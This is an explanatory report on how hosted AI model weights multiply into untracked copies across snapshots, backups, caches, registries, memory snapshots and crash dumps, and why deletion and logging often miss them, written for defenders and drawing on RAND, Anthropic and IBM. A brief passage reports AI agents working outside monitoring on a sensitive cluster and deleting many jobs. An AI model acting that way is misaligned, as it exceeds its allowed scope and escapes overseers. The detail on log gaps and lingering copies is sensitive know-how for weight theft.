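# Untracked copies of AI model weights in snapshots, backups, caches and test environments

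## What a secondary copy of model weights is, and who may not know of it

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts to make the model perform well. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored in ordinary files that are easy to copy. To serve users, a company loads these files onto processors in a data centre, which often belongs to someone else. Storage systems and the people who run them then make further copies, such as snapshots of a disk's contents, nightly backups or files left on a test machine.

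The primary copy of a model's weights is the one that the developer or its host knowingly guards as the source for all others. A secondary copy is any other stored copy of all or part of the weights. A secondary copy is untracked if it is missing from the developer's register of where its weights are, even if an engineer at the host could locate it.

### Why one copy is enough

Training a frontier model, one that matches the best of its time, takes thousands of processor-years and enormous amounts of data. Running the finished model takes far less. RAND (2024), an American research institute, interviewed 32 experts for a study of weight theft. It found that thieves would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, once they had the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words),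 compared with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might infer it from them anyway.

A thief also escapes most of the safeguards. Much of what stops a public chatbot from helping with a cyberattack is separate software that the developer runs around the model, such as filters on prompts and answers. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post interpreting Anthropic's report for security specialists, says that Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Claude Mythos 5 but has broader filters. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have had Mythos 5. The copy would still include any refusals trained into the weights, but whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to remove them.

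Developers cannot recall a leaked copy of a model. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked by 2024. It cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the Mistral leak to an employee of an early-access customer. By his account, the leak came from a secondary copy outside Mistral's own systems.

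The size of a copy follows from simple arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are a model's individual weights. A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte (TB) at 8 bits per parameter, two terabytes at 16 bits, and half a terabyte if compressed to 4 bits. RAND assumed that frontier models reach terabytes and treated their size as an advantage for the defender, because a large transfer is easier to notice or block. Sending one terabyte takes about two and a quarter hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days if the owner limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second.

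That advantage applies only where outbound transfers are limited. A secondary copy in another account, or at another company, is subject to whatever limit exists there, and a transfer between two accounts at the same cloud provider may never cross the developer's network. A terabyte is also not conspicuous in itself, since it fits on a consumer hard drive and a large host stores many thousands of times as much.

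### Developer, host and customer

American cloud providers supply the infrastructure for many frontier developers, as Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* pointed out. Amazon began selling access to Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service in 2023, and Google did the same through Vertex AI in 2024. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In each case the developer owns the weights, and another company, the host, owns the machines that store and run them.

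How much the developer can see depends on who operates the service. A developer that runs the model on rented machines in its own cloud account can list its disks and read its logs, but it cannot see what the provider does on the underlying infrastructure. If the host operates the service, the host holds those lists and logs, and the developer sees only what its contract entitles it to see. The host can list every disk it owns but may not know which ones hold weights, because weights look like any other data to a backup administrator.

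The host's customer ordinarily sees only the model's answers. The exception is on-premises deployment, one of five settings that RAND considered, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently. The customer then becomes a host, and its existing backup and testing routines can copy the weights. An untracked copy need not be a secret, since whoever set up the schedule that made it may have had no reason to tell the developer.

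Developers' dependence on hosts has led to a public dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities.) This limit is hard to dispute, since a processor needs the weights in readable form to compute with them. Confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even while a program uses it, would raise the limit. RAND's experts strongly favoured it but in mid-2024 did not consider it ready for production. The essay also claims that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy, which is more contestable because it depends on whether the policy covers espionage by a host's own staff. The limit matters for secondary copies either way, and it applies to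 each host separately, so the weights of a developer with three hosts are at most as secure as the weakest host.

### Storage, keys and logs

Cloud companies store data in two main ways. Disk storage works like the drive in a computer, in that a machine attaches it and reads files from it. Object storage keeps whole files under names in a large shared service, and any program with the right permission can fetch them over a network. Weights are commonly kept in object storage and copied to disks near the processors when a model starts. Further copies take several forms, which differ in what happens to them when someone deletes the original.

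| Form | What it is | After someone deletes the original |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A saved state of a disk at one moment, from which a user can recreate the disk | Remains until someone deletes it too |
| Machine image | A template for starting virtual machines (simulated computers on shared hardware), with one or more disk snapshots inside | Remains, along with its snapshots |
| Replica | A copy that the system keeps in step with its source, often in another region, so that service can continue after a failure | Depends on settings: some systems pass deletions on, others do not |
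| Backup | A copy for recovery after loss or damage, usually made on a schedule | Remains until its retention period ends |
| Cache | A temporary copy close to the processors, which makes a model load faster | Remains until the system needs the space or someone wipes the machine |

Encryption at rest scrambles data on the storage medium, so someone who steals a drive can't read it without the key. The protection depends on where the key is stored. If the key is in a separate key management system, a thief needs both the copy and permission to use the key. If one account can read the copy and use the key, encryption does not stop a thief who takes over that account. A secondary copy can also lose its encryption, for instance when an engineer decrypts the weights for a test and saves the result on an unencrypted disk.

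Two kinds of log can help reveal a theft. A management log records changes to cloud resources, such as who created a snapshot or shared it with another account. A data-access log records reads and writes of the stored data. Providers generally keep management logs by default, but data-access logs contain far more entries and often cost extra, so many owners leave them off. Without them, the owner may have no record of a download from object storage. Neither log records the reading of a file from an attached disk, which only the machine's operating system could record. When someone copies a snapshot into an outside account, the owner's management log may show the sharing, but activity on the new copy is recorded in the other account's logs.

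Copying also leaves the original file in place, so staff don't have the missing data that alerts them to many other incidents. According to rud.is's account of Anthropic's risk report, AI agents outside the company's monitoring once worked on a cluster with very sensitive resources and deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone.

### The way around the guarded copy

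RAND's study lists 38 routes by which an attacker might get at weights. One of them, "Additional (Less Secure) Copies of Sensitive Data", belongs to a group of routes that bypass the main security system. RAND distinguishes copies made on purpose from those left by accident. The first kind includes backups and local copies for a research team, which the security team either does not know of or has not spent enough on protecting. Accidental copies include checkpoints (saved states of a model during training), other files left over from a training run, and a researcher's temporary copy that was never deleted. There may be nobody who knows that these accidental copies exist.

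The developer can find out about a deliberate copy by asking its owner, but an accidental copy has no owner, so the developer can find it only by searching the storage.

RAND's evidence for this route comes from other kinds of data. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop containing records on 17.5 million veterans and service members. Attackers reached backups of Uber's user data in a non-production environment, which is used for development or testing. A Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick containing confidential security plans in the street. These cases show that organisations lose track of sensitive copies and that some of those copies reach outsiders. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens with weights, because far fewer organisations hold weights.

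A partial copy of a model's weights is also less dangerous than a partial copy of a customer database, because a tenth of the database is still worth stealing, while a tenth of the weights will not run. A complete copy of the weights is worse than a copy of most databases, because the developer cannot cancel and replace stolen weights the way a bank can with stolen cards.

RAND concludes that otherwise comprehensive security does not protect the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Spending more on securing the primary copy cannot make up for that gap. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about some threats, such as eavesdropping on a machine's physical emissions, but relatively little about digital threats, including this group.

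### How well developers protect weights now

RAND also proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system can probably withstand. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops most opportunistic efforts by professionals, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, the kind that top nations can mount more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 is for the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority, and RAND judged it out of reach in 2024. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and control over copies of the weights is first required at level 2. The experts largely agreed on what the two lowest levels require but disagreed more about the higher ones, and some thought that no system could seriously hinder a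 level 5 attacker.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen would have the companies isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow model development, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

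Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair. Without that access, reviewers may have missed controls that would raise the rating, but they would also have had little chance of finding forgotten snapshots or old checkpoints that would lower it. The rating also describes each company as a whole, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes, so it does not show how any particular host stores the weights it holds.

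Anthropic's account of its defences is similar to the reviewers'. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. An appendix on weight security, summarised by rud.is, describes the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard from Anthropic's policy that is numbered separately from RAND's levels. The protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of protecting against those attackers.

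The exclusion of insiders predates the report. Anthropic (2026) records on its Responsible Scaling Policy web page that a May 2025 revision excluded all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 standard. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. RAND's level 3 does cover insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's level 3. This gap matters for secondary copies because the person best placed to exploit a copy the company has lost track of is the insider who made it and still knows about it.

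The appendix names ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, and restrictions on where in the cloud data may be stored. The storage restriction comes closest to addressing stray copies. The list, as rud.is gives it, does not include an inventory of copies, although Anthropic may well keep one without saying so, and it redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls. Anthropic expects protecting weights to get harder because stealing them becomes more attractive as the company closes other ways of extracting a model's abilities, and because new computing capacity keeps being added at providers whose security is uneven. Each new provider has its own backup schedules and caches, and its own staff who know where the copies are.

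## How one hosted model becomes many copies

A developer may deliver a model to a host only once, but the host then needs the files in several regions and on the machines that serve users. Software makes many of the resulting copies automatically, following settings that an engineer chose for speed or recovery. Cloud providers and makers of serving software document these settings in detail but publish little about how they host frontier models. The copies listed here are common in cloud computing, but a given frontier host may make only some of them.

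| Copy | Who or what makes it | How long it lasts | How much of the model | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-storage copy | Developer or host, by hand or in a release script | Until someone deletes it, plus any recovery period | Whole | Host's, or developer's own cloud account |
| Regional replica | A replication rule, automatically once someone sets it | The same, and it may outlast the original | Whole | Usually the same account, sometimes a recovery account |
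| Local disk cache | Serving software, automatically where caching is on | Until the deployment ends, the disk fills up or someone wipes the machine | Usually whole | Operator of the serving machines |
| Machine-to-machine copy | Distribution software, automatically as machines download | As long as the local cache | Pieces at first, then whole | Operator of the serving machines |
| Registry package or container image | Release process, for each version | Until a person or a retention rule removes it | Whole | Owner of the registry |
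| Disk snapshot | Backup schedule or an engineer | Until its retention period ends, or indefinitely if nobody set one | Everything on the disk | Owner of the disk, or a backup account |
| Machine image | Engineer or build process | Until someone withdraws it and deletes its snapshots | Everything on the included disks | Whoever made the image |
| Saved processor and GPU memory | Serving software or an engineer, sometimes in the background | Until someone deletes it, unless a time limit applies | Whatever that server had loaded | Owner of the serving cluster |
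| Crash dump | Operating system, automatically where settings allow | Until a person or a clean-up job removes it | Whatever was in memory, often incomplete | Operator of the machine |
| Converted, split or lower-precision version | Engineer or release process | Until someone deletes it | Whole, or one part per file | Wherever the conversion ran |

### From delivery to the serving regions

The host usually keeps its first copy in object storage, which Google Cloud treats as the source for loading weights onto serving machines. A host with users on several continents may keep a copy in each region, because moving a terabyte across an ocean for every new machine is slow and expensive. A replication rule can automatically copy each new file in a bucket (a named storage area) to the other regions. If an engineer saves an experimental version of the model in the same bucket, the rule may copy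 that too.

The provider also spreads each object over several drives in case one fails. Neither a customer nor a thief with the customer's password can open these internal copies separately, so they add a risk only from someone inside the provider.

Engineers also make ad hoc copies. Qi, Zhang and Zhou write in *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (2026) that companies often download weights with improvised scripts, copy them by hand between storage buckets or distribute them over unsecured shared file systems. Qi, Zhang and Zhou maintain open-source tools meant to replace these practices, and they give no figures for how common they are. A copy made by hand has no expiry date unless the person who made it sets one.

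### Copies on the serving machines

To answer a request, a machine needs the weights in the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic. *FlashBoot* (2026), a paper on fast loading, lists four occasions when a machine has to load them: when the model is first deployed, when demand rises, when the system recovers from a fault, and when the operator brings back a model it had unloaded to free capacity. *InstantInfer* (2026) also lists updates to the weights and changes to how the operator divides a model among GPUs. GPUs are idle while the weights load, so hosts have a strong reason to keep the weights close by. According to the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a system called FlashServe cut start-up delays by a factor of up to 49 compared with loading from object storage.

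The simplest arrangement is to keep a full copy of the model on every machine. In *The problem* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation behind the cluster-management software Kubernetes, the engineer Pavan Madduri gives the example of a cluster of 200 machines that each need a local copy of a 130 GB model, or 26 TB in all. Spreading the loading over several servers doesn't necessarily reduce the number of copies. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) notes that in two earlier systems that do this, each server still receives and holds its own copy.

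Whether a machine keeps its copy on disk depends on the product and its default settings. *Model weights caching and image caching*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a cache that is off by default. Once a customer turns it on, the software copies the weights to the local disk of every eligible machine before that machine serves users, and removes them when the customer deletes the deployment. Each deployment has its own directory, so two deployments of one model on the same machine store it twice. AWS's *InferenceComponentDataCacheConfig* describes another setting, which keeps the model files and the serving program on every machine the service starts.

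AMD's *Model Caching* describes serving software that caches models by default, in storage shared between services. The software still accepts an older setting, "Never", but now handles it as a request for a dedicated cache. An auditor who read "Never" in an old configuration file would wrongly conclude that there was no cached copy.

The open-source serving software KServe leaves its cache off by default. When an administrator turns it on, KServe downloads the model to each machine in a chosen group and reports how many copies are available. This count is useful to anyone compiling a register, but it can omit weights that are on the disk. If two settings name different folders, KServe doesn't detect the downloaded files and keeps starting new downloads.

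A cluster doesn't need a disk copy of the weights for every machine. NVIDIA's *Model Caching* recommends one shared volume that all the machines read. For larger clusters, it describes software that copies weights directly from one machine's GPU memory to another's, or streams them from object storage into GPU memory. If the machines have no shared storage, a setting makes each one write its own local cache. NVIDIA's *Helm Model Caching* describes a similar shared cache, which the first program fills and later programs reuse.

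It is unclear how much slower start-up would be if a host kept fewer local copies. AWS attributes most of the start-up delay of large models to downloading weights and fetching the serving program. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* found that loading the weights took only 5–11% of start-up time, and that compiling code took longest. Both can be true if the paper's servers already had the weights nearby. In that case, the delay from weights comes from downloading them over the network, and a shared copy on fast storage in the same building might work nearly as well as 100 local ones.

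Machines can also pass the weights to one another. Dragonfly, the distribution software in Madduri's example, cuts a model into pieces and has each machine share the pieces it has already received. One machine fetches the model from the source, which cuts traffic from the source from 26 TB to about 130 GB. The source's data-access log would show roughly one download, although 200 machines end up with the model. *Faster image pulls at scale* (Lee, 2026) describes the same approach at Crusoe, a cloud host, where every machine that already has a file acts as a mirror of the central store. Permissions on the central store then no longer fully control who can obtain the file, because the machines also distribute it.

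*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a different design, in which Huawei Cloud pools the memory and fast disks of many machines and keeps the model there in blocks that all of them can use. When eight instances loaded a 671-billion-parameter model at once, each took about 2,560 seconds from object storage but about 320 seconds from the pool. When a new version arrives, blocks of the old one stay until the pool runs short of space, so a withdrawn model has no fixed deletion date.

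### Registries and container images

A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and a registry stores such images and supplies them to machines. Some teams put the model weights inside the image. In conference slides, Tyagi (2026), a marketer at the software company Broadcom, calls this the old way because every model update means rebuilding and redeploying the whole image. The newer way is to store the weights in the registry as a separate package, which the machine attaches when the program starts. According to Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod*, this feature is stable and on by default in version 1.36.

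Registries make further copies. Qi and colleagues describe automatic replication from a central registry to regional ones, and "preheating", which copies a model to chosen machines' disks before demand rises. Their registry, Harbor, also logs each upload, download and deletion, and can automatically remove versions that were never released. A registry therefore adds copies, but they are easier to list than files scattered across storage buckets.

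Copies left on the machines are harder to control. By default, Kubernetes removes unused images from a machine only when the disk is nearly full. In OKD, a version of Kubernetes, removal starts by default when the disk is 85% full and stops when usage falls to 80%. A 1 TB model on an otherwise empty 8 TB disk takes up an eighth of the space, so removal might never start. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes an optional age limit for unused images, but the count starts over whenever the Kubernetes program on that machine restarts.

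### Disk snapshots and machine images

Engineers often convert and package a model on a build machine before it goes to the registry, and that machine's disk may be on the same backup schedule as every other disk. AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshots* says that AWS doesn't back up its customers' disks automatically, so someone has to set up a snapshot schedule, which then runs by itself. Infracost's *Google Compute Engine*, a page from a maker of cost-control software, warns that scheduled snapshots on Google's cloud stay indefinitely if nobody sets a retention period. The storage company NetApp describes copying snapshots to other regions for recovery and turning them into new disks for development and testing.

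Snapshots can take up much less space than full copies. AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work* explains that the first snapshot stores every block (small section) of data on the disk, while each later one stores only the blocks that have changed and refers to earlier snapshots for the rest. In AWS's example, a disk holds 10 GiB (a gibibyte, or GiB, is slightly more than a gigabyte) at the first snapshot, 4 GiB of that changes before the second, and the owner adds 2 GiB before the third. The three snapshots take up 16 GiB, while three full copies would take up 32 GiB.

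Some ordinary actions create a full snapshot instead of an incremental one. AWS converts an incremental snapshot into a full one when a customer moves it to the cheaper archive tier. A snapshot is also full if it comes from a disk that someone recreated under a different encryption key, or from another account's shared snapshot.

A machine image of a build machine includes any weights on the disks it captures. Google Cloud suggests loading container images onto a disk, making a disk image from that disk, and using the image to create a disk for every new serving machine. If the container images contain the weights, so do the disk image and each new disk.

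### Saved memory and crash dumps

To start a model, the software must compile code and prepare the GPUs as well as load the weights. Several tools avoid repeating the compilation and preparation by saving a running server's memory and restoring it on another machine. *CRIUgpu* (2025) combined CPU and GPU state in a single snapshot, which contains a running model's weights because they are in GPU memory.

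Google's Kubernetes service can take a snapshot of a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program. According to Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots*, the saved GPU state includes model weights, and the service writes it to object storage. The program can trigger the snapshot when it is ready, or an administrator can do so at any time. If the weight files are still in the pod's local storage, the snapshot holds the weights twice, so a 100 GB model produces a snapshot of about 200 GB, according to Google Cloud's *Trigger a Pod snapshot*. Automatic clean-up is optional and depends on when a server last used the snapshot, so one in regular use can last indefinitely. The customer creates the storage bucket, according to Google Cloud's *Prepare for Pod snapshots*, so the snapshot sits in the customer's account.

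NVIDIA is developing a similar tool, which saves memory to storage that other machines can read. Its snapshot of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, took up 129 GiB. NVIDIA's *Snapshot* describes an automatic mode in which the first server starts normally and the software saves its memory in the background. The software makes a separate snapshot for each combination of settings, including numerical precision, the split across GPUs and the maximum text length. An engineer who tries three maximum text lengths can therefore leave three saved copies of the same weights without requesting any.

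These snapshots may also be hard to recognise. *Cloudburst*, a blog post on fast starts, describes saving the contents of GPU memory in a new form instead of reusing the original weight files. A search for the usual file names would miss such a copy.

For now, the public tools suit smaller models. NVIDIA's tool supports one GPU, and its support for several is still in preview. Google's tool supports pods with several GPUs only on L4 machines, and it doesn't support TPUs, Google's own AI processors. The largest L4 machine has eight GPUs with 24 GB of memory each, or 192 GB in total, so a 1 TB model wouldn't fit. A large host could build its own tool, and NVIDIA is working on support for models spread over several machines.

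When a program crashes, the operating system can also save its memory so that engineers can look for the fault. This crash dump includes any weights in ordinary memory, where they are often held during loading. Some serving software also moves weights out of GPU memory, and NVIDIA measured more than 120 GiB of such data for gpt-oss-120b. Hosts commonly limit the size of dumps or turn them off, so a dump of a large model may be incomplete. If staff attach a dump to a support request, it leaves the host's account.

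### Converted, split and lower-precision versions

A host may need to convert the weights for its own processors or store them at lower precision to save memory. A 4-bit version may perform slightly worse than a 16-bit original, but it is still a complete model, and a thief can copy it in a quarter of the time.

Splitting is different because a single part won't run on its own. If an operator divides a 1 TB model equally among eight GPUs, each part is about 125 GB. Splitting protects the model only if the parts are in different places. The eight GPUs are often in one machine, and the eight files may be in one folder. A model is harder to steal if it spans several machines and each machine downloads only its own part.

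Conversion also makes copies harder to track, since the new files differ from the originals in name, size and fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents). Someone comparing their fingerprints against the developer's list would find no match. The new files start out wherever the engineer ran the conversion, often on a build or test machine, and can be copied elsewhere for testing.

### How far this applies to frontier models

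Most of the documentation uses models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers publish the weights. An extra copy of a public model does little more than take up disk space, so the people who wrote this software had little reason to limit copies. A host with secret weights has good reason to be stricter. It could stream the weights directly into GPU memory, encrypt local disks with a key that each machine receives only at start-up, or leave machines that hold weights out of the backup schedule.

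Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish little about how many copies of Claude or GPT they hold, where those copies are or how long they last. Anthropic restricts where in the cloud data may be stored, which could prevent some of these copies, but the public summary doesn't explain how the restriction applies to a host's caches and snapshots. The Huawei paper gives more detail about large-scale hosting, but it describes the design of one system and not all of its backups.

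Some copying is hard to avoid at any host. A popular model runs on many machines, and each group of machines needs a complete set of weights in memory. The host must also replace failed machines quickly, which is easier when the weights are stored nearby. Frontier hosts therefore probably have local caches and regional replicas in some form. Build-disk snapshots and leftover conversions depend much more on each engineering team's habits, and outsiders have no good way to estimate how common they are.

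### An illustrative count

Suppose a host serves a 1 TB model from three regions and keeps a recovery copy in a fourth. Each of its 120 serving machines caches the full model locally. The host also has three registry copies, one copy in a staging system, and daily snapshots of one build disk, kept for 14 days. These numbers are illustrative.

| Location | Places from which someone could restore the model | Approximate storage |
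|---|---|---|
| Object storage in four regions | 4 | 4 TB |
| Local caches on serving machines | 120 | 120 TB |
| Registries | 3 | 3 TB |
| Daily snapshots of the build disk | 14 | 1.07 TB |
| Staging system | 1 | 1 TB |
| Total | 142 | 129 TB |

The snapshot figure assumes that the disk holds little besides the model and that 5 GB of other data changes each day. The first snapshot then takes 1 TB, and the other 13 add a total of 65 GB. If engineers had replaced the model with a newly trained version every day, nearly every block would have changed and the 14 snapshots would have needed about 14 TB.

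Anyone who can restore a disk from any one of the 14 snapshots gets the whole model, even though the snapshots look like one copy on a storage bill. Each snapshot has its own identifier and list of accounts that may use it, so an engineer can share the one from the third day with another company while the other 13 stay private. Deleting any 13 of them still leaves the model fully recoverable from the remaining one.

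The risk doesn't rise in proportion to the total of 142 places. The 120 caches make up 85% of that total, but they probably share one configuration, and an administrator can secure or remove them together. An intruder who controls the cluster could also reach them all at once. If the host streamed weights into memory and kept no local caches, 22 places would remain, including the build-disk snapshots and the staging copy, which a security team is most likely to overlook.

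### Why deletion leaves data behind

When the host retires the model, an engineer may delete its files from object storage and believe they are gone. Storage services make deletion slow or reversible to protect customers from accidental and malicious deletion. If a bucket has versioning on, deleting or overwriting a file hides the old version without removing it, and someone with the right permission can still read it.

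Soft delete is similar but has a time limit. New Google Cloud buckets keep deleted files for seven days by default, during which the owner can restore them but nobody can permanently remove them. Google Cloud's *Set and manage soft delete policies* explains that if the owner later shortens the period, files already deleted keep the old one. Google advises customers to turn soft delete off for buckets that hold memory snapshots to save money. Doing so also means that weights in those buckets don't linger after deletion.

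Backups can have a locked retention period, which prevents even their owner from deleting them early. Google Cloud's backup service for Kubernetes lets a customer lock new backups for up to 90 days, and later changes to the backup plan don't shorten the lock on existing ones. If a developer's contract requires deletion within 30 days, its host could be technically unable to comply. Google's service also lets customers set no maximum age, in which case it never deletes the backups automatically.

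Disk snapshots can remain after the disk is deleted, and even deleting a snapshot may leave most of its data in place. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot* explains that deletion removes only blocks that no other snapshot uses. In one of AWS's examples, a first snapshot holds 10 GiB and a second relies on 6 GiB of it, so those 6 GiB remain when the owner deletes the first. Some customers also set up a Recycle Bin, which keeps deleted snapshots longer.

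These delays add up. If engineers in the illustrative example removed the weights from the build disk on 1 June, just after the daily snapshot, that snapshot would remain until 15 June. A seven-day Recycle Bin rule would keep it recoverable until 22 June. If the engineers deleted the whole disk instead, a schedule that deletes the oldest snapshot only when it makes a new one might keep the remaining snapshots indefinitely.

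Machine images can prevent snapshots from being deleted. AWS does not allow the snapshot of an image's main disk to be deleted until the owner deregisters the image, even if the owner has already disabled it. The AWS web console hides disabled images unless the user selects a filter to show them, so an engineer could see the deletion fail and not find the cause.

Memory snapshots need separate attention. Google Cloud's *Restore a workload from a Pod snapshot* explains that deleting the policy that creates snapshots stops new snapshots and restores, but the stored files remain until someone deletes the snapshot itself. NVIDIA has a setting for what happens to automatic snapshots when a customer deletes the deployment that made them. Whoever retires the model has to check that setting before deleting the deployment, because its configuration may be gone afterwards.

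## What breach surveys show about forgotten data

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often developers or hosts lose track of weight files. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of organisations that suffered breaches of other data, such as customer records and business documents. In one widely quoted annual survey, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews, and IBM pays for the research, analyses the answers and publishes the results.

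### Shadow data in the 2024 edition

Shadow data is data in places that an organisation's security team does not know about or manage. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* was the first edition to cover it. The Ponemon Institute conducted 3,556 interviews at 604 organisations breached between March 2023 and February 2024. Shadow data was involved in 35% of the breaches, or about 211. These breaches cost $5.27 million on average, compared with about $4.5 million for the others, and took organisations longer to deal with.

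| Average time | With shadow data | Without shadow data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To identify the breach | 220 days | 169 days | 51 days |
| To contain it | 71 days | 58 days | 13 days |
| Total | 291 days | 227 days | 64 days |

The total was 64 days longer than the 227 days for other breaches, an increase of 28%. IBM reports 24.7% because it divides the 64 days by the midpoint of the two totals. Discovering the breach took up most of the extra time. In either kind of breach, a thief would have had ample time to copy a model's weights, even over a restricted connection.

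IBM's examples of shadow data are data that workers share through unauthorised applications or upload to unofficial cloud storage. IBM doesn't mention snapshots, backups or caches. A quarter of the shadow-data breaches involved only data stored on the organisation's own premises, so the problem isn't confined to the cloud.

Definitions of shadow data vary in ways that affect whether copies of weights count. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes it as company data outside the centralised, secured system, usually because workers saved it elsewhere. WatersTechnology's *IBM report finds ‘shadow’ data significant contributor to data breaches* describes it as data sources in different environments that no single entity controls. Under this second definition, weights stored with three cloud hosts would be shadow data even if the developer had listed every copy.

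IBM's definition may be too narrow for a developer's purposes. A host's IT department manages its own nightly backups, so it would have no reason to call them shadow data, even if they contain weights missing from the developer's register.

### What the later editions measured

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) dropped the shadow-data figures but still reported on breaches of data spread over several environments, such as a public cloud and the organisation's own data centre. The 2026 edition also seems to have no shadow-data figures. None appear among the main findings on the web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), or in two detailed accounts of that edition, ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) and Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

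The closest item in the 2026 edition is "shadow IT", which IBM, as quoted by ComplexDiscovery, defines as a lack of visibility into the number and location of applications. IBM associated it with costs $201,165 above the average. An organisation could know all its applications and still have forgotten snapshots, so this figure can't replace the one from 2024. The 35% figure comes from breaches that happened about three years ago.

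Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives the 2026 costs by storage location and reports that data on an organisation's own premises now accounts for the largest share of breaches, at 30%. With these figures and Baker Donelson's figures on time, the three editions can be compared.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations | 604 | 600 | 602 |
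| Breaches involving shadow data | 35% | Not reported | No figure in published summaries |
| Breaches of data in several environments | 40% | 30% | Below 30% |
| Average cost of those breaches | $5.03 million | $5.05 million | $5.39 million |
| Time to identify and contain them | 283 days | 276 days | 256 days |
| Time for all breaches | 258 days | 241 days | 247 days |

Storing data in several environments doesn't reliably indicate that it is untracked, since a developer can keep weights in three clouds and list every copy. A host can also lose track of a copy inside one building. In the earlier illustrative count, all 142 places from which someone could restore the model might be in one public cloud, which IBM would treat as a single environment.

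These breaches took 35 days longer than the average for all breaches in the 2025 edition, but only 9 days longer in the 2026 edition. Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, so the fall may only reflect who took part.

### Shadow data and shadow AI

Both later editions focused much more on shadow AI. IBM's *What data leaders need to know* defines this as AI tools that employees adopt without oversight from the IT or security team. An employee who pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot is using shadow AI. A forgotten snapshot of a build disk is shadow data, and it can exist in a company where nobody uses an unapproved AI tool. The two overlap if the chatbot's provider keeps the records, because the employer doesn't manage that copy.

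Some coverage conflates shadow data with shadow AI. IBM's *Hidden risk of shadow data and shadow AI* attributes higher breach costs to both in its headline, but the extra cost it reports comes only from the question about shadow data. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells data-control software, makes a clearer distinction. It says that shadow IT typically left data in the wrong place, whereas with shadow AI an unapproved tool actively processes the data.

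The share of breached organisations that reported a security incident involving shadow AI rose from 20% in the 2025 edition to 43% in the 2026 edition. The rise concerns what employees do with AI tools, so the 43% is not an update of the 35% for shadow data, and it does not show that organisations are losing track of twice as much data as before. A developer could ban every unapproved tool and still not find any stray checkpoints.

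### Breaches of AI models and applications

The 2026 edition also covers attacks on organisations' AI systems, which seem closer to weight theft. IBM (2026) reported that more than 20% of the 602 organisations had suffered a breach of AI models or applications. ComplexDiscovery gives the exact share as 21%, or about 126 organisations, up from 13% a year earlier.

The most common causes, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations and compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data). If these percentages refer to the organisations with an AI breach, each represents about 34 organisations. Of the organisations with such a breach, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI systems.

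Cloud misconfiguration is the cause most relevant to secondary copies, because it could include a storage bucket that the owner left open. IBM doesn't say how many of these incidents exposed weights. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes an AI-related breach as an attack on AI models or applications, so a hijacked customer-service chatbot counts as well as a stolen model. Several of the other incident types don't require a copy of the weights. In model inversion, for example, an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct private training data.

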